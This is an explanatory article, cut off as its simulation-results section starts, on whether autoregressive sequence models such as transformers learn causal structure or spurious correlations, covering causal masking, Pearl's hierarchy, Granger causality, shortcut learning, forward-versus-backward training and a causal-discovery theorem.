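# Do autoregressive sequence models learn causes or correlations?

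## Sequence models, causation and spurious correlation

An autoregressive model predicts each element of a sequence, such as a word, a daily price or a sensor reading, from the elements before it. The language models behind chatbots are autoregressive, as are many forecasting systems and some systems that control robots. Causes come before their effects, but learning to predict the future from the past does not guarantee that a model learns what causes what, because many things precede an event without causing it. A falling barometer helps a forecaster predict a storm, for example, but holding the needle in place will not prevent the rain. The term "causal mask" can suggest that these models learn causes, but it refers to the rule that stops such a network from reading later positions in the sequence.

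Researchers disagree about whether autoregressive models learn causes or only correlations, and part of the disagreement is over what these terms mean. The terms come from two fields, causal inference and the study of why trained networks fail when conditions change.

### Next-step prediction

The probability of a whole sequence x splits into a product of one-step predictions:

p(x) = p(x1) p(x2 | x1) p(x3 | x1, x2) ⋯ p(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

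The vertical bar means "given". For the phrase "it was raining", the product is the probability of "it", times the probability of "was" given "it", times the probability of "raining" given "it was". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any sequence, regardless of how the world produced it.

At each step, an autoregressive model outputs a probability for every possible next element. The penalty, known as log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the element that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the steps in the data. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same penalty to numerical time series, where it becomes the squared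 error between forecast and outcome under the assumption of bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise.

A model's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies of what comes next, given the past. The model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature of the past that improves the forecast. Adding a feature Z to the information a forecast already uses reduces the lowest attainable loss by the mutual information between Z and the next element, given that other information. This reduction does not depend on whether Z causes the next element or only shares a cause with it. For example, a barometer that tracks air pressure perfectly improves a storm forecast as much as the air pressure itself would.

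### Causes as equations

Explaining what the barometer lacks requires a definition of "cause" that goes beyond prediction. The usual definition is based on the structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its direct causes and noise. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) write each equation as v ← f(parents, noise), where the "parents" are the direct causes of v. They use an arrow because the dependence runs one way.

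An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(X=x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x, which cuts the link between X and its usual causes and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y if someone made X equal x in every case, whereas P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x.

A hypothetical hospital example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much a correlation can differ from a causal effect. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients nearly always have hypertension, and the others never do. Physicians give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with hypertension and 10 per cent of those without. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills all the others who do. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per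 cent of the others survive.

| | Survival among patients who happened to be in this group | Survival if everyone were put in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| No drug | 0.32 | 0.40 |

In the hospital's records, the drug appears to more than double a patient's chance of survival, but giving it to everyone would cut survival from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It causes hypertension, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug, and it also helps patients survive.

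Suppose an autoregressive model trains on records that list only the treatment and then the outcome. With enough records, its forecast of survival after the drug approaches 0.74. That forecast is correct for the next patient in the same hospital, and further training on such records will not move it towards 0.25.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives everyday examples of each:

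- **Association**, or seeing: what does a symptom tell me about a disease? The matching quantity is P(y | x).
- **Intervention**, or doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go? The matching quantity is P(y | do(x)).
- **Counterfactual**, or imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? Here one asks what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen.

In the hospital example, a counterfactual question is what share of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. From the equations, the share is about 2 per cent. No trial could measure it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to those same patients with the drug.

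Observational data, recorded while a system runs by itself, belong to the level of association. Interventional data, recorded while someone sets some of the variables, belong to the level above. According to Pearl, a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one, so passive observation cannot answer questions about interventions "regardless of how big the data". This is because different mechanisms can produce identical observational data.

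Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two fair coins per patient. In one world, the first coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the second determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another world, patients get the treatment when their two coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads, or if they are treated and their coins land tails and then heads. Without intervention, the second condition is never met, because patients whose coins differ aren't treated. Both worlds therefore produce the same table, in which each combination of treatment and recovery appears a quarter of the time. But if someone treats everybody, half of the patients recover in the first world and three quarters in the second. Even a model that fits the table perfectly can't distinguish the two worlds.

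Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that agrees with it on all observational data but disagrees on some intervention. Similarly, even complete interventional data almost always fail to determine all of a model's counterfactuals. Exceptions exist, but a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

Assumptions from outside the data can make it possible to calculate a causal effect from observational records. Suppose the hospital also records hypertension, and an analyst knows that physicians prescribe based on hypertension and that resistance affects the prescription only through it. The analyst can then compute survival separately for treated patients with and without hypertension, and weight the two results by how common hypertension is in the whole population. Treated patients with hypertension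 all survive, as do about 1.6 per cent of the other treated patients. Since 23.75 per cent of the population has hypertension, the weighted average is 0.25, which is the true survival rate if everyone were treated. The analyst knew to weight by hypertension because of the assumptions, not the records. When only one causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect) fits both the data and a set of assumptions, researchers call the graph identifiable. Much of the argument over sequence models is about whether such assumptions are reasonable.

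### Granger causality

Time series analysis has its own notion of causality, which requires no intervention. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* (Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1969 definition by the economist Clive Granger. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if X's past improves the forecast of Y beyond what Y's own past gives. Granger originally compared forecasts made from "all available information" with and without X, but in practice analysts have only the recorded variables. The definition is close to log loss, which also falls when X adds something new to the forecast of Y.

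One time series Granger-causes another if it helps forecast it. This does not establish interventional causation, which requires that setting the first series from outside would change the second. An unrecorded variable that drives both series can produce Granger causality without interventional causation. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) gives an example in which a hidden cause reaches one series after one time step and another after two. The earlier series Granger-causes the later one, although disturbing it would have no effect on the later one.

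### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Researchers who study failures of trained networks use a separate vocabulary, developed mostly for image classifiers. A common example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background predicts the label well. But the background does not determine the type of bird, and a robin beside a lake is still a landbird. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, which is an association that holds in the training data but fails when conditions change because it does not rest on the mechanism of interest. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as classifying birds by their background, is called a shortcut.

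*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this work, distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, like the tendency of waterbirds to be near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed them. According to the survey, whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the proper evidence and the bird's shape would be a shortcut.

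Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answers there. The shortcut becomes visible under a distribution shift, when the data a model is given later differs from the data it trained on. In the bird example, the later data might be a new collection in which landbirds stand by lakes as often as in fields.

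Worst-group accuracy can reveal the problem without new data. It is the lowest accuracy in any group of examples with the same label and spurious attribute. A set of 1,000 photographs might contain 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A program that classifies the birds only by background gets 950 right, an average accuracy of 95 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it gets every landbird on water wrong.

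Language models can learn shortcuts too. The 2024 survey counts next-token prediction among the training tasks that do nothing to prevent them, because the task specifies the right answer but not how the model should reach it.

### Three questions and three views

People who ask whether a sequence model "learns causes" may be asking whether its inputs come earlier in time than what it predicts, whether its internal features match the causes that produced the data, or whether its predictions stay accurate when a correlation no longer holds.

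Questions about timing, internal features and robustness call for different evidence. Researchers can settle the question of timing by inspecting the data and the network's design. To learn about internal features, they train a simple decoder to predict a causal variable from the network's activations, and may then overwrite those activations to see whether the output changes as it should. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) did both in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, using a network they had trained on text about small structural causal models. To test robustness, researchers need test data in which the correlation has been deliberately broken.

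We can infer little about the other questions from a favourable answer to one of them. A barometer reading does not cause a storm, yet forecasts based on it work across many towns until someone tampers with the instrument. A bird classifier might represent the bird's shape accurately inside the model and still base its answer on the background. It might also pass a test with swapped backgrounds by relying on the photographer's signature, which the test left in place.

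Three views recur in the literature. Wang and colleagues hold that, under stated assumptions about the data, a network trained to predict the next step recovers the causal graph behind a time series. Pearl holds that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its objective. Butkus and Kriegeskorte hold that the answer depends on what the training data contains, because text describes interventions and their results, and a model may discover causal structure by learning to predict these descriptions.

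## What masking time steps does and does not guarantee

The causal mask works inside the attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In an attention layer, each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions. It computes a score for every position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then takes a weighted average of what the others hold. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the masked version as:

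A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V, where M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

Here QKᵀ/√d holds the scores, V holds the contents to average, and M is the mask. Row i belongs to the position that reads and column j to the position it reads from. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, and the exponential of −∞ is 0. Suppose the second of three positions has scores of 2, 1 and 3. Without the mask, its weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of its information comes from the later position. With the mask, they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

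The other operations in a transformer work on one position at a time, so stacking layers does not let information from later positions reach earlier ones. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, express this through the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Every entry that links an output to a later input is zero, so the table is lower-triangular.

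Masking prevents leakage during training. The network receives a whole sequence at once and predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word) in parallel. Without the mask, it could copy the fifth token from the input instead of predicting it from the first four. The training loss would fall almost to zero, but the model would be useless for writing text, because the fifth token does not exist yet when the model has to produce it.

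The mask also makes the product of the model's predictions a valid probability distribution over whole sequences, because each prediction is conditioned only on earlier tokens and its probabilities for the next token sum to 1. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. The model can therefore generate a sequence one token at a time, appending each sampled token without changing what it computed for earlier positions.

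None of these properties depends on what the sequence describes. They would hold for a patient's records, for the same records in reverse, or for a list of random numbers.

### A shortcut that respects the mask

A model can satisfy the mask and still rely on a spurious correlation. For example, suppose a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An earlier variable X and a later variable Y each independently copy Z with probability 0.9, and X has no effect on Y. The model predicts Y from X.

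When X is 1, Z is also 1 with probability 0.9. The chance that Y is 1 is therefore:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If someone sets X to 1 from outside, Z and Y are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5. The model's best forecast differs from this probability by 32 percentage points, even though the model never reads a later step.

Training pushes the model to use X, because using it correctly gives an average log loss of 0.47, while ignoring it gives 0.69. If X later becomes a coin flip independent of Z, the model's accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Its log loss rises to 0.96, worse than the 0.69 from ignoring X, because it still makes confident predictions from a signal that no longer carries information.

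The outcome changes if Z itself appears in the past. The best predictor then uses Z alone and reaches an accuracy of 0.9, because X adds nothing about Y once Z is known. Its accuracy therefore doesn't fall if X breaks. But this requires an accurate record of Z. Suppose the model instead sees a measurement of Z that is right 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to those in X. When the measurement is 1 and X is 0, the probability that Y is 1 is only 0.35, so the best predictor outputs 0, in agreement with X. The mask is identical in all these cases, and the difference comes from what the record contains.

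### Removing history

One possible remedy is history masking, which removes or randomly drops earlier steps from the model's input. Researchers have also tried it on systems that learn to act by imitation. In the example, deleting X removes the shortcut, but with Z hidden, it also removes the only evidence about Y, so accuracy immediately falls to 0.5.

Whether deleting X is worthwhile depends on how X might fail. If X becomes a coin flip, a model that uses it has an accuracy of 0.5, the same as a model trained without it, so deletion doesn't improve accuracy. Deletion would improve accuracy if X became wrong more often than right. Log loss also penalises misplaced confidence, so by that measure deletion helps once X tracks Z in fewer than about 54 per cent of later cases and is a coin flip in the rest.

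A later copy of X restores the shortcut. If a clerk copies each barometer reading into the next day's log, the model can use the copy after the original is deleted and return to an accuracy of 0.82. Removing the shortcut therefore requires finding every later step that contains information about X.

Shortening the history can even create a shortcut. Suppose the record lists Z, then X, then Y, where Z causes Y and X only tracks Z. A model that sees the full history relies on Z and is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever happens to X. A model that sees only the latest step must rely on X. Its accuracy is 82 per cent, and that holds only while X tracks Z. A rule that keeps only recent steps favours the shortcut whenever the cause comes earlier.

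If the model can detect when X has been randomly dropped, its best strategy is to use X whenever it is present and predict without it otherwise. This training prepares the model for missing data, but it does not discourage the model from relying on X when X is present.

*Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of copies in language models. The researchers gave models prompts with a few labelled examples followed by a new case to classify. Because the mask prevents early examples from drawing on later ones, they repeated the later examples at the front of the prompt. Repetition alone helped little, which they attribute to a shortcut in which the model repeats the label from an example's earlier copy instead of working out how inputs relate to labels. They then changed the mask so that each example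 could no longer read its own copy, and average performance improved over ordinary prompts by 8.4 per cent on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and by 10.5 per cent on one with 65 billion.

The mask worked because the researchers knew exactly where the copies were, but it left an indirect path open. With four examples, the third cannot read its own copy, but it can read the first example, which has already read that copy. The improvement suggests that the models made little use of this path.

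### Hiding steps from attention

The same kind of path exists whenever a designer limits attention but leaves the input intact. Many models use sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to itself and the positions just before it. With a window of 4, position 19 attends to positions 16 to 19. In the next layer it attends to the same positions, but position 16 now holds information from position 13. Each layer extends the reach by three positions, so after six layers position 19 can depend on position 1.

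A model with L layers and a window of w positions can reach back L(w−1) steps. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive this by adding w−1 for each layer, and *LT2* (2026) gives a short proof by induction for a single layer applied repeatedly. A six-layer model with a window of 4 can therefore reach back 18 steps, so that window does not hide an X from ten steps ago. Cutting old steps out of the input is stricter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this restricts the whole computation, so every derivative with respect to a removed step is zero.

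The formula gives the furthest possible reach, but real models may use much less. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes a language model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, which gives a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that the model could retrieve information from only about one window back, with the limit between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens. One explanation, from MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, is that information becomes diluted as it passes from layer to layer, so the effective reach stays near one window however many layers there are. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) instead describes a reach that grows with depth, but much more slowly than the formula allows.

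Some information from masked time steps still gets through. DeLise and Cromelin placed a secret code in a prompt, followed it with filler text and asked five models to pick the code from four options. The models kept only the computed states of the latest 512 positions. In one condition, the researchers retained those states as the window moved on. In another, they recomputed them from the last 512 tokens alone, which removed any influence of earlier tokens. With recomputation, accuracy fell to 24.4 per cent, about chance, as soon as the code left the window.

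With retained states, a small Qwen model was right 32 per cent of the time after the code's own state had gone, Llama 3.1 8B 82 per cent, Mistral 7B 97 per cent and Muse Glimmer 100 per cent. Later positions had stored information about the code while they could still attend to it. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, Mistral still scored 89 per cent when the code was ten positions past the window's edge. These distances are tiny compared with the theoretical span, so the result is compatible with a practical limit of about one window. But a shortcut may need only one bit, such as whether X was 0 or 1, and that bit could persist even when a model cannot retrieve a specific item from far back.

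Many recent models mix windowed layers with layers that attend to the entire past. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that starts with a full-attention layer and has another after every three windowed layers. Each windowed layer therefore receives input that already draws on the entire past, so the window does not hide any earlier time step from the model as a whole.

### The order of tokens, events and causes

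So far, "earlier" has meant earlier in the sequence. Sequence order need not match the order in which events happened or the direction of causation.

| Text | Order of tokens | Order of events | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained, so the street is wet | rain, wet street | rain, wet street | rain wets the street |
| The street is wet because it rained | wet street, rain | rain, wet street | rain wets the street |
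| The barometer fell, and then a storm came | barometer, storm | barometer, storm | falling air pressure leads to both |

The mask depends only on the order of tokens. In a series of sensor readings, this usually matches the order of events, so the mask at least keeps the model from predicting a cause from its later effect. But text can mention an effect before its cause. A model that reads "the street is wet because" has to predict the cause from the effect, and the mask allows this.

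The order of image tokens may not reflect any sequence of events. Models that handle both pictures and text cut a picture into patches and arrange them in a row, and the mask prevents earlier patches from using information from later ones. Pei and colleagues lifted this restriction for image tokens in existing models, without retraining them. When image tokens could use the text that followed them, the score on a test of reading text in pictures rose from 32.0 to 38.5. On a task about predicting actions from several images, giving image tokens access to everything that followed made almost no difference (39.8 against 39.9). Lifting the mask between text tokens badly disrupted the models' predictions. The mask suits text because the model has to generate text one token at a time, but there is no comparable reason to mask a picture that is available in full from the start.

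The chain rule doesn't favour any order either. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a list of all 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like "3×4=12". A reader going forwards can't know either factor in advance, so each adds 2.2 to the log loss, and the answer then adds nothing. A reader going backwards through "3×4=12" has a log loss of 1.91 on the final 2, 1.1 on the 1 and 1.39 on the 4, and then knows that the remaining factor is 3. The total is 4.4 in both directions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove the general result for any fixed reordering of the tokens. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, and multiplying the ratios cancels everything except the probability of the whole sequence.

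The same freedom extends to equations that look causal. In the earlier example, we could say that Y is a coin flip and that X copies it with probability 0.82. This description reproduces all the observations of X and Y, even though Y comes later and does not cause X. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that such equations exist for any ordering of the variables. Only a further requirement, such as that the equations be simple, can single out one ordering.

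### Reversing the text

In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of symmetry: next-token training does not distinguish forward text from reversed text, which may limit what models learn about causes. The paper's main theorem is that for every setting of a model's parameters, there is a matching setting that gives the same loss on the reversed text as the original gives on the normal text. Sahasrabudhe assumes that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, cuts reversed text into the same pieces in reverse order, apart from a renaming of the pieces. He also assumes that the model either represents positions relative to each other or has its position numbering flipped.

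The proof also requires reversing the mask along with the text. In the sentence "rain wets streets", a normal model predicts "wets" from "rain". In the mirrored sentence, "streets wets rain", a model with a mirrored mask still predicts "wets" from "rain", which is now to its right. The losses are equal because the computation is the same. A model with the usual mask would have to predict "wets" from "streets", and the theorem doesn't show that this is equally easy.

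The chain rule establishes that the lowest attainable loss is the same in both directions, so the ideal loss can't show which direction runs from cause to effect. A trained model's predictions can still depend on direction. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges that language is not statistically reversible, since reversed English looks nothing like English. A model that came close to the lowest loss on normal text would therefore give "rain wets streets" a much higher probability than "streets wets rain".

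Sahasrabudhe reports no experiments but predicts that matched training runs on normal and reversed text should show indistinguishable learning curves. Several groups have made this comparison.

### Forward and backward models compared

Papadopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 had people guess the next or previous letter of a text. Guessing backwards felt much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

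Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of networks that were identical except that one predicted text forwards and the other backwards. With 405 million parameters, the backward model's final loss was 0.76 per cent higher in English and 2.65 per cent higher in French. The gap tended to grow with model size and context length. At 5 million parameters, the backward English model was slightly better. Among the larger models, the forward model had the lower loss in all eight languages of the main experiments, and two older types of network gave similar results.

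Luo and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for details that break the equivalence, such as leaving out the marker that opens a sequence or retraining the tokenizer on reversed text. They list Papadopoulos and colleagues among those who retrained the tokenizer, but that team did so only as a check and used one tokenizer for both directions in its main runs. Luo and colleagues then trained 27 models on neuroscience papers under stricter rules. The forward models still had a small advantage, which widened as the models grew. A third group of models, trained on tokens in a fixed scrambled order, did far worse than the forward and backward models, although the theory gives all three groups the same minimum.

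Other results are less uniform. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found similar loss curves in both directions for models trained from scratch, though a gap below 1 per cent would be hard to see on these curves. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) found that backward models can beat forward ones on some multiple-choice tests.

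In the largest comparison, *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, alongside matching forward models. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. At 7 billion parameters, the backward model scored 62 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, against 67 per cent for the forward model. The gap was wider on trivia questions (39 against 57 per cent) and programming problems (1 against 13 per cent).

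On average, a token is exactly as uncertain given everything before it as given everything after it, because in either direction the uncertainties of the tokens add up to the uncertainty of the whole text. The gap in loss therefore has to come from what a finite network manages to learn in each direction. Yin and colleagues instead attribute it to the "forward-causal structure" of language, under which the words before a token give more information about it, on average, than the words after it, but this cannot be true of the text itself.

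Papadopoulos and colleagues offer an explanation of that kind. They trained models on strings that contained two prime numbers followed by their product. The primes and the product determine each other, but factoring is much harder than multiplying. The lowest possible loss was 17.6 in both directions. The forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model 30.2, and the backward model learned less than one bit about the larger prime from the product. They suggest that languages evolve into forms that are easy to learn in the direction people speak and hear them.

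An advantage for forward models thus shows that one direction is easier to compute. The easier direction may sometimes be the one from cause to effect, because many effects are simple functions of their causes, while inferring the causes from the effects is complicated. But the two can differ. In the example with Z, X and Y, predicting Y from X is exactly as hard as predicting X from Y, and neither causes the other. None of these experiments varied causal direction separately from grammar, style or storytelling habits, which also run forwards.

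### Sensitivity to order

Researchers can also test a single model for a sense of direction by giving it the same text in different orders. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) uses a measure of irreversibility from physics to compare the probability a model gives to a text with the probability it gives to the text reversed. When every token was reversed, the difference mostly reflected broken grammar. Reversing the order of the sentences was more informative, and the difference tended to be larger when each sentence described a consequence of the one before.

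Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, scored all 24 arrangements of four-sentence texts. The original order ranked higher than average even when the sentences had no causal relation, because the text's author had chosen that order. Across five models, causal order accounted for 71 to 93 per cent of the original order's advantage in rank. That share fell to between 0 and 21 per cent when Taguchi omitted a single space at the start of each text. Many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space, so rearranging the sentences produced token sequences that the tokenizer would never create. The effect returned when Taguchi tokenized each arrangement afresh, so the models do appear to be sensitive to the order of causally related sentences. However, the causal texts describe events in the order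 they happened, so the score cannot distinguish knowledge of causes from knowledge of what usually comes next. Distinguishing the two requires texts that name the effect first, which some other tests of language models use.

*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) examines how models that answer questions about videos process information about time. When the researchers reversed the frames but left the position labels unchanged, the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions fell by 15.45 percentage points. Reversing the labels but not the frames lowered it by less than 2 points. The researchers also blocked attention between chosen parts of the input. From the results, they concluded that information about time builds up from frame to frame and gathers in the last one before passing to the words of the question.

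A section titled "Beyond Correlation to Causality" describes a test with yes-or-no questions whose correct answer flips when the video runs backwards. The test let the question attend to only one frame at a time. When the video was reversed, the frames that had helped most now hurt most, and those that had hurt most now helped most. The section presents this as evidence that the model captures temporal information mainly through "causal inference".

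Blocking attention is an intervention on the network, so the study supports causal claims about which parts of the network affect its answer. But it did not test whether the model has learned what causes what in the videos. To say whether a door is opening or closing, a model has to use the order of the frames, and reversing them should reverse its answer. It can do this without representing whether a hand or the wind moved the door.

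## The view that next-step prediction recovers causal structure

Order in time is useful evidence about causes, though it does not identify them by itself. If one step in a record causes another, the earlier step must be the cause, so the direction of any causal link is known before training starts. A model trained to predict the next step also learns more than pairwise correlations, because it learns what each past value adds to the prediction once the others are known.

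Suppose A causes B one step later, and B causes C one step after that. Let B = A + noise and C = B + noise, where A and both noise terms have variance 1. A and C have a correlation of 0.58, yet the best forecast of C from A and B is B alone. If a model has learned this forecast, changing A while holding B fixed does not change its prediction. Similarly, X became redundant in the earlier example once the record included the common cause Z.

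Wang and colleagues argue that these cases are typical. If certain assumptions about the data hold, the past values that a good forecaster's predictions depend on are the direct causes, and researchers can find them without intervening in the system.

### The theorem

Their theorem concerns several numerical series recorded at regular steps. Each new value Y arises from an equation of this form:

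Y = f(parents, U, N)

The parents are the earlier recorded values that directly cause Y. U stands for influences that nobody recorded, and N is noise that is independent of everything else. The function f can be linear or nonlinear. There are four main assumptions:

- A1, conditional exogeneity: once the parents are known, the other past values carry no information about U.
- A2, no instantaneous effects: no variable affects another within the same time step.
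- A3, lag coverage: the stretch of past that the model reads includes all the parents.
- A4, faithfulness: causal influences do not cancel each other exactly, so every statistical independence in the data follows from the graph.

Write x for one past value, such as the reading of the third sensor two steps ago. Theorem 1 says that x is a direct cause of Y exactly when

H = E[(∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂x)²] > 0

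The derivative measures how much the log probability of the actual outcome changes when x changes slightly. Squaring it keeps increases and decreases from cancelling, and E averages over the data. H reflects changes in the whole predicted distribution, not just its mean. If a rumour made tomorrow's share price more volatile without changing its expected value, the slope of the average forecast would be zero, but H would be positive.

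The theorem applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution well. Wang and colleagues chose transformers because they scale to large datasets. A convolutional network, an older design, did about as well in many of their tests.

### How the proof works

The proof has a statistical step and two causal steps. H is zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere, which means that the predicted distribution of Y does not change with x when the other past values stay fixed. Y is then, by definition, conditionally independent of x given the rest of the past. This statistical step uses only probability, so it applies equally to causes of Y and to variables that predict Y without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm.

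A1 then implies that H is zero for variables that are not parents of Y. Y depends only on its parents, U and N, so if the other past values carry no further information about U, and none about N, they carry none about Y. A4 implies that H is positive for the parents. Conditioning on other past values cannot block a direct arrow from a parent x to Y, so under faithfulness x and Y must remain dependent.

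The statistical step is close to Granger causality, extended from the average forecast to the full distribution. Wang and colleagues credit the economists Halbert White and Xun Lu, who showed in 2010 that under conditional exogeneity, the absence of Granger causality coincides with the absence of structural causation, apart from exceptional cases. The new theorem excludes those cases by assuming faithfulness, and it gives a quantity that can be computed from a trained network.

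The theorem also requires the past values to vary freely enough to have a joint density over a rectangular region, which excludes cases where one variable exactly copies another. A barometer that tracks air pressure perfectly therefore falls outside the theorem, because neither ever changes without the other in the data.

### The assumption about hidden causes

The causal conclusion depends mostly on A1. Suppose an unrecorded variable Z has variance 1. Let X = Z + noise and a later Y = Z + noise, where each noise term is independent and has variance 1. X has no effect on Y.

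The covariance of X and Y is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so the best forecast of Y is 0.5X. The squared slope is 0.25 and the variance of Y around the forecast is 1.5, so H = 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. H is positive even though X does not cause Y. X carries information about the hidden Z without being a parent of Y, which violates A1, so the example does not contradict the theorem.

More data or a better model would not help. A world in which X does cause Y, with a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.5, would produce the same joint distribution of X and Y. The analyst has to justify A1 from knowledge of the system.

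Wang and colleagues note that A1 is weaker than the usual assumption that there are no hidden common causes. For instance, A1 holds if a hidden shock occurs independently at each step and affects all the series at once, because earlier readings then carry no information about the next shock. It generally fails if the hidden cause persists over time, as a season or a patient's constitution does, or if it reaches one series before another.

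A1 also permits a hidden common cause of Y and one of its real parents. Let Y = Z + 0.5X + noise, so that X now has a real effect on Y. The best forecast has a slope of 1 because it combines the effect of X with the information X carries about Z. The theorem correctly gives an arrow from X to Y, but raising X by one unit would raise Y by only 0.5, half the slope. A correct graph therefore does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions.

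If the effect of X is −0.5 instead, the slope is exactly zero and the forecast no longer reveals the arrow. A4 excludes this kind of cancellation. Wang and colleagues reasonably consider it a minor worry, since almost any change in the numbers would end it. Persistent hidden causes are far more common than exact cancellations.

### What the mask cannot enforce

Wang and colleagues write that causal masking and autoregressive decoding "enforce temporal precedence (A2)". The mask keeps the model from using same-step values as inputs. But A2 requires that the system itself contain no same-step effects, and the choice of network cannot change whether it does.

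Whether next-step prediction recovers causal structure often depends on how frequently someone takes readings. Suppose a heater warms a room within minutes, but the log has one entry per hour. Each hour, the heater's output X equals 0.8 times its previous value plus noise, and the temperature Y equals the current X plus noise. A masked model has no access to the current X, so it forecasts Y as 0.8 times the previous hour's X. The squared slope is 0.64, and the method draws an arrow from the previous hour's output to the temperature, although that output affects the temperature only through the current output. Another recorded variable that controls the heater with an hour's delay can also appear as a direct cause of the temperature.

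The paper acknowledges elsewhere that unobserved same-step effects resemble hidden confounders and lead to spurious arrows. It suggests passing the transformer's graph to a conventional algorithm that can handle such effects.

### From a trained forecaster to a graph

To apply the theorem, Wang and colleagues train a transformer to minimise squared error. This suits Gaussian noise of constant variance, for which H is the average squared slope of the forecast, divided by the noise variance. Their method is less general than the theorem because the forecast doesn't describe effects on variance, such as the rumour's.

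They then use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a network's output over its inputs. In their version, the relevance of an input is its value multiplied by a modified gradient. They average the absolute relevance over many samples. For a linear forecast with standardised Gaussian inputs, this average is proportional to the size of the slope. For a nonlinear forecast, it approximates the quantity in the theorem.

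The theorem distinguishes zero relevance from positive relevance, but a trained network almost never gives an input a relevance of exactly zero, so the method needs a cutoff. In the main experiments, the method keeps the k highest-scoring inputs for each target. With 10 variables and 5 past steps, each target has 50 candidate causes. Setting k = 3 assigns three causes to every variable, even one that has none, and keeps 30 arrows in total.

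Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured how much the forecast changed. These changes correlated strongly with the relevance scores, so the scores reflect what the forecaster uses. But this test changes the model's input, not the system itself. In the example with the hidden Z, raising the input X by one unit raises the forecast by 0.5, even though raising the real X would not change Y.

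### Results in simulations

The researchers generated series from known graphs in which each variable had three parents on average. They scored the recovered graphs by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of recovered arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that are recovered).

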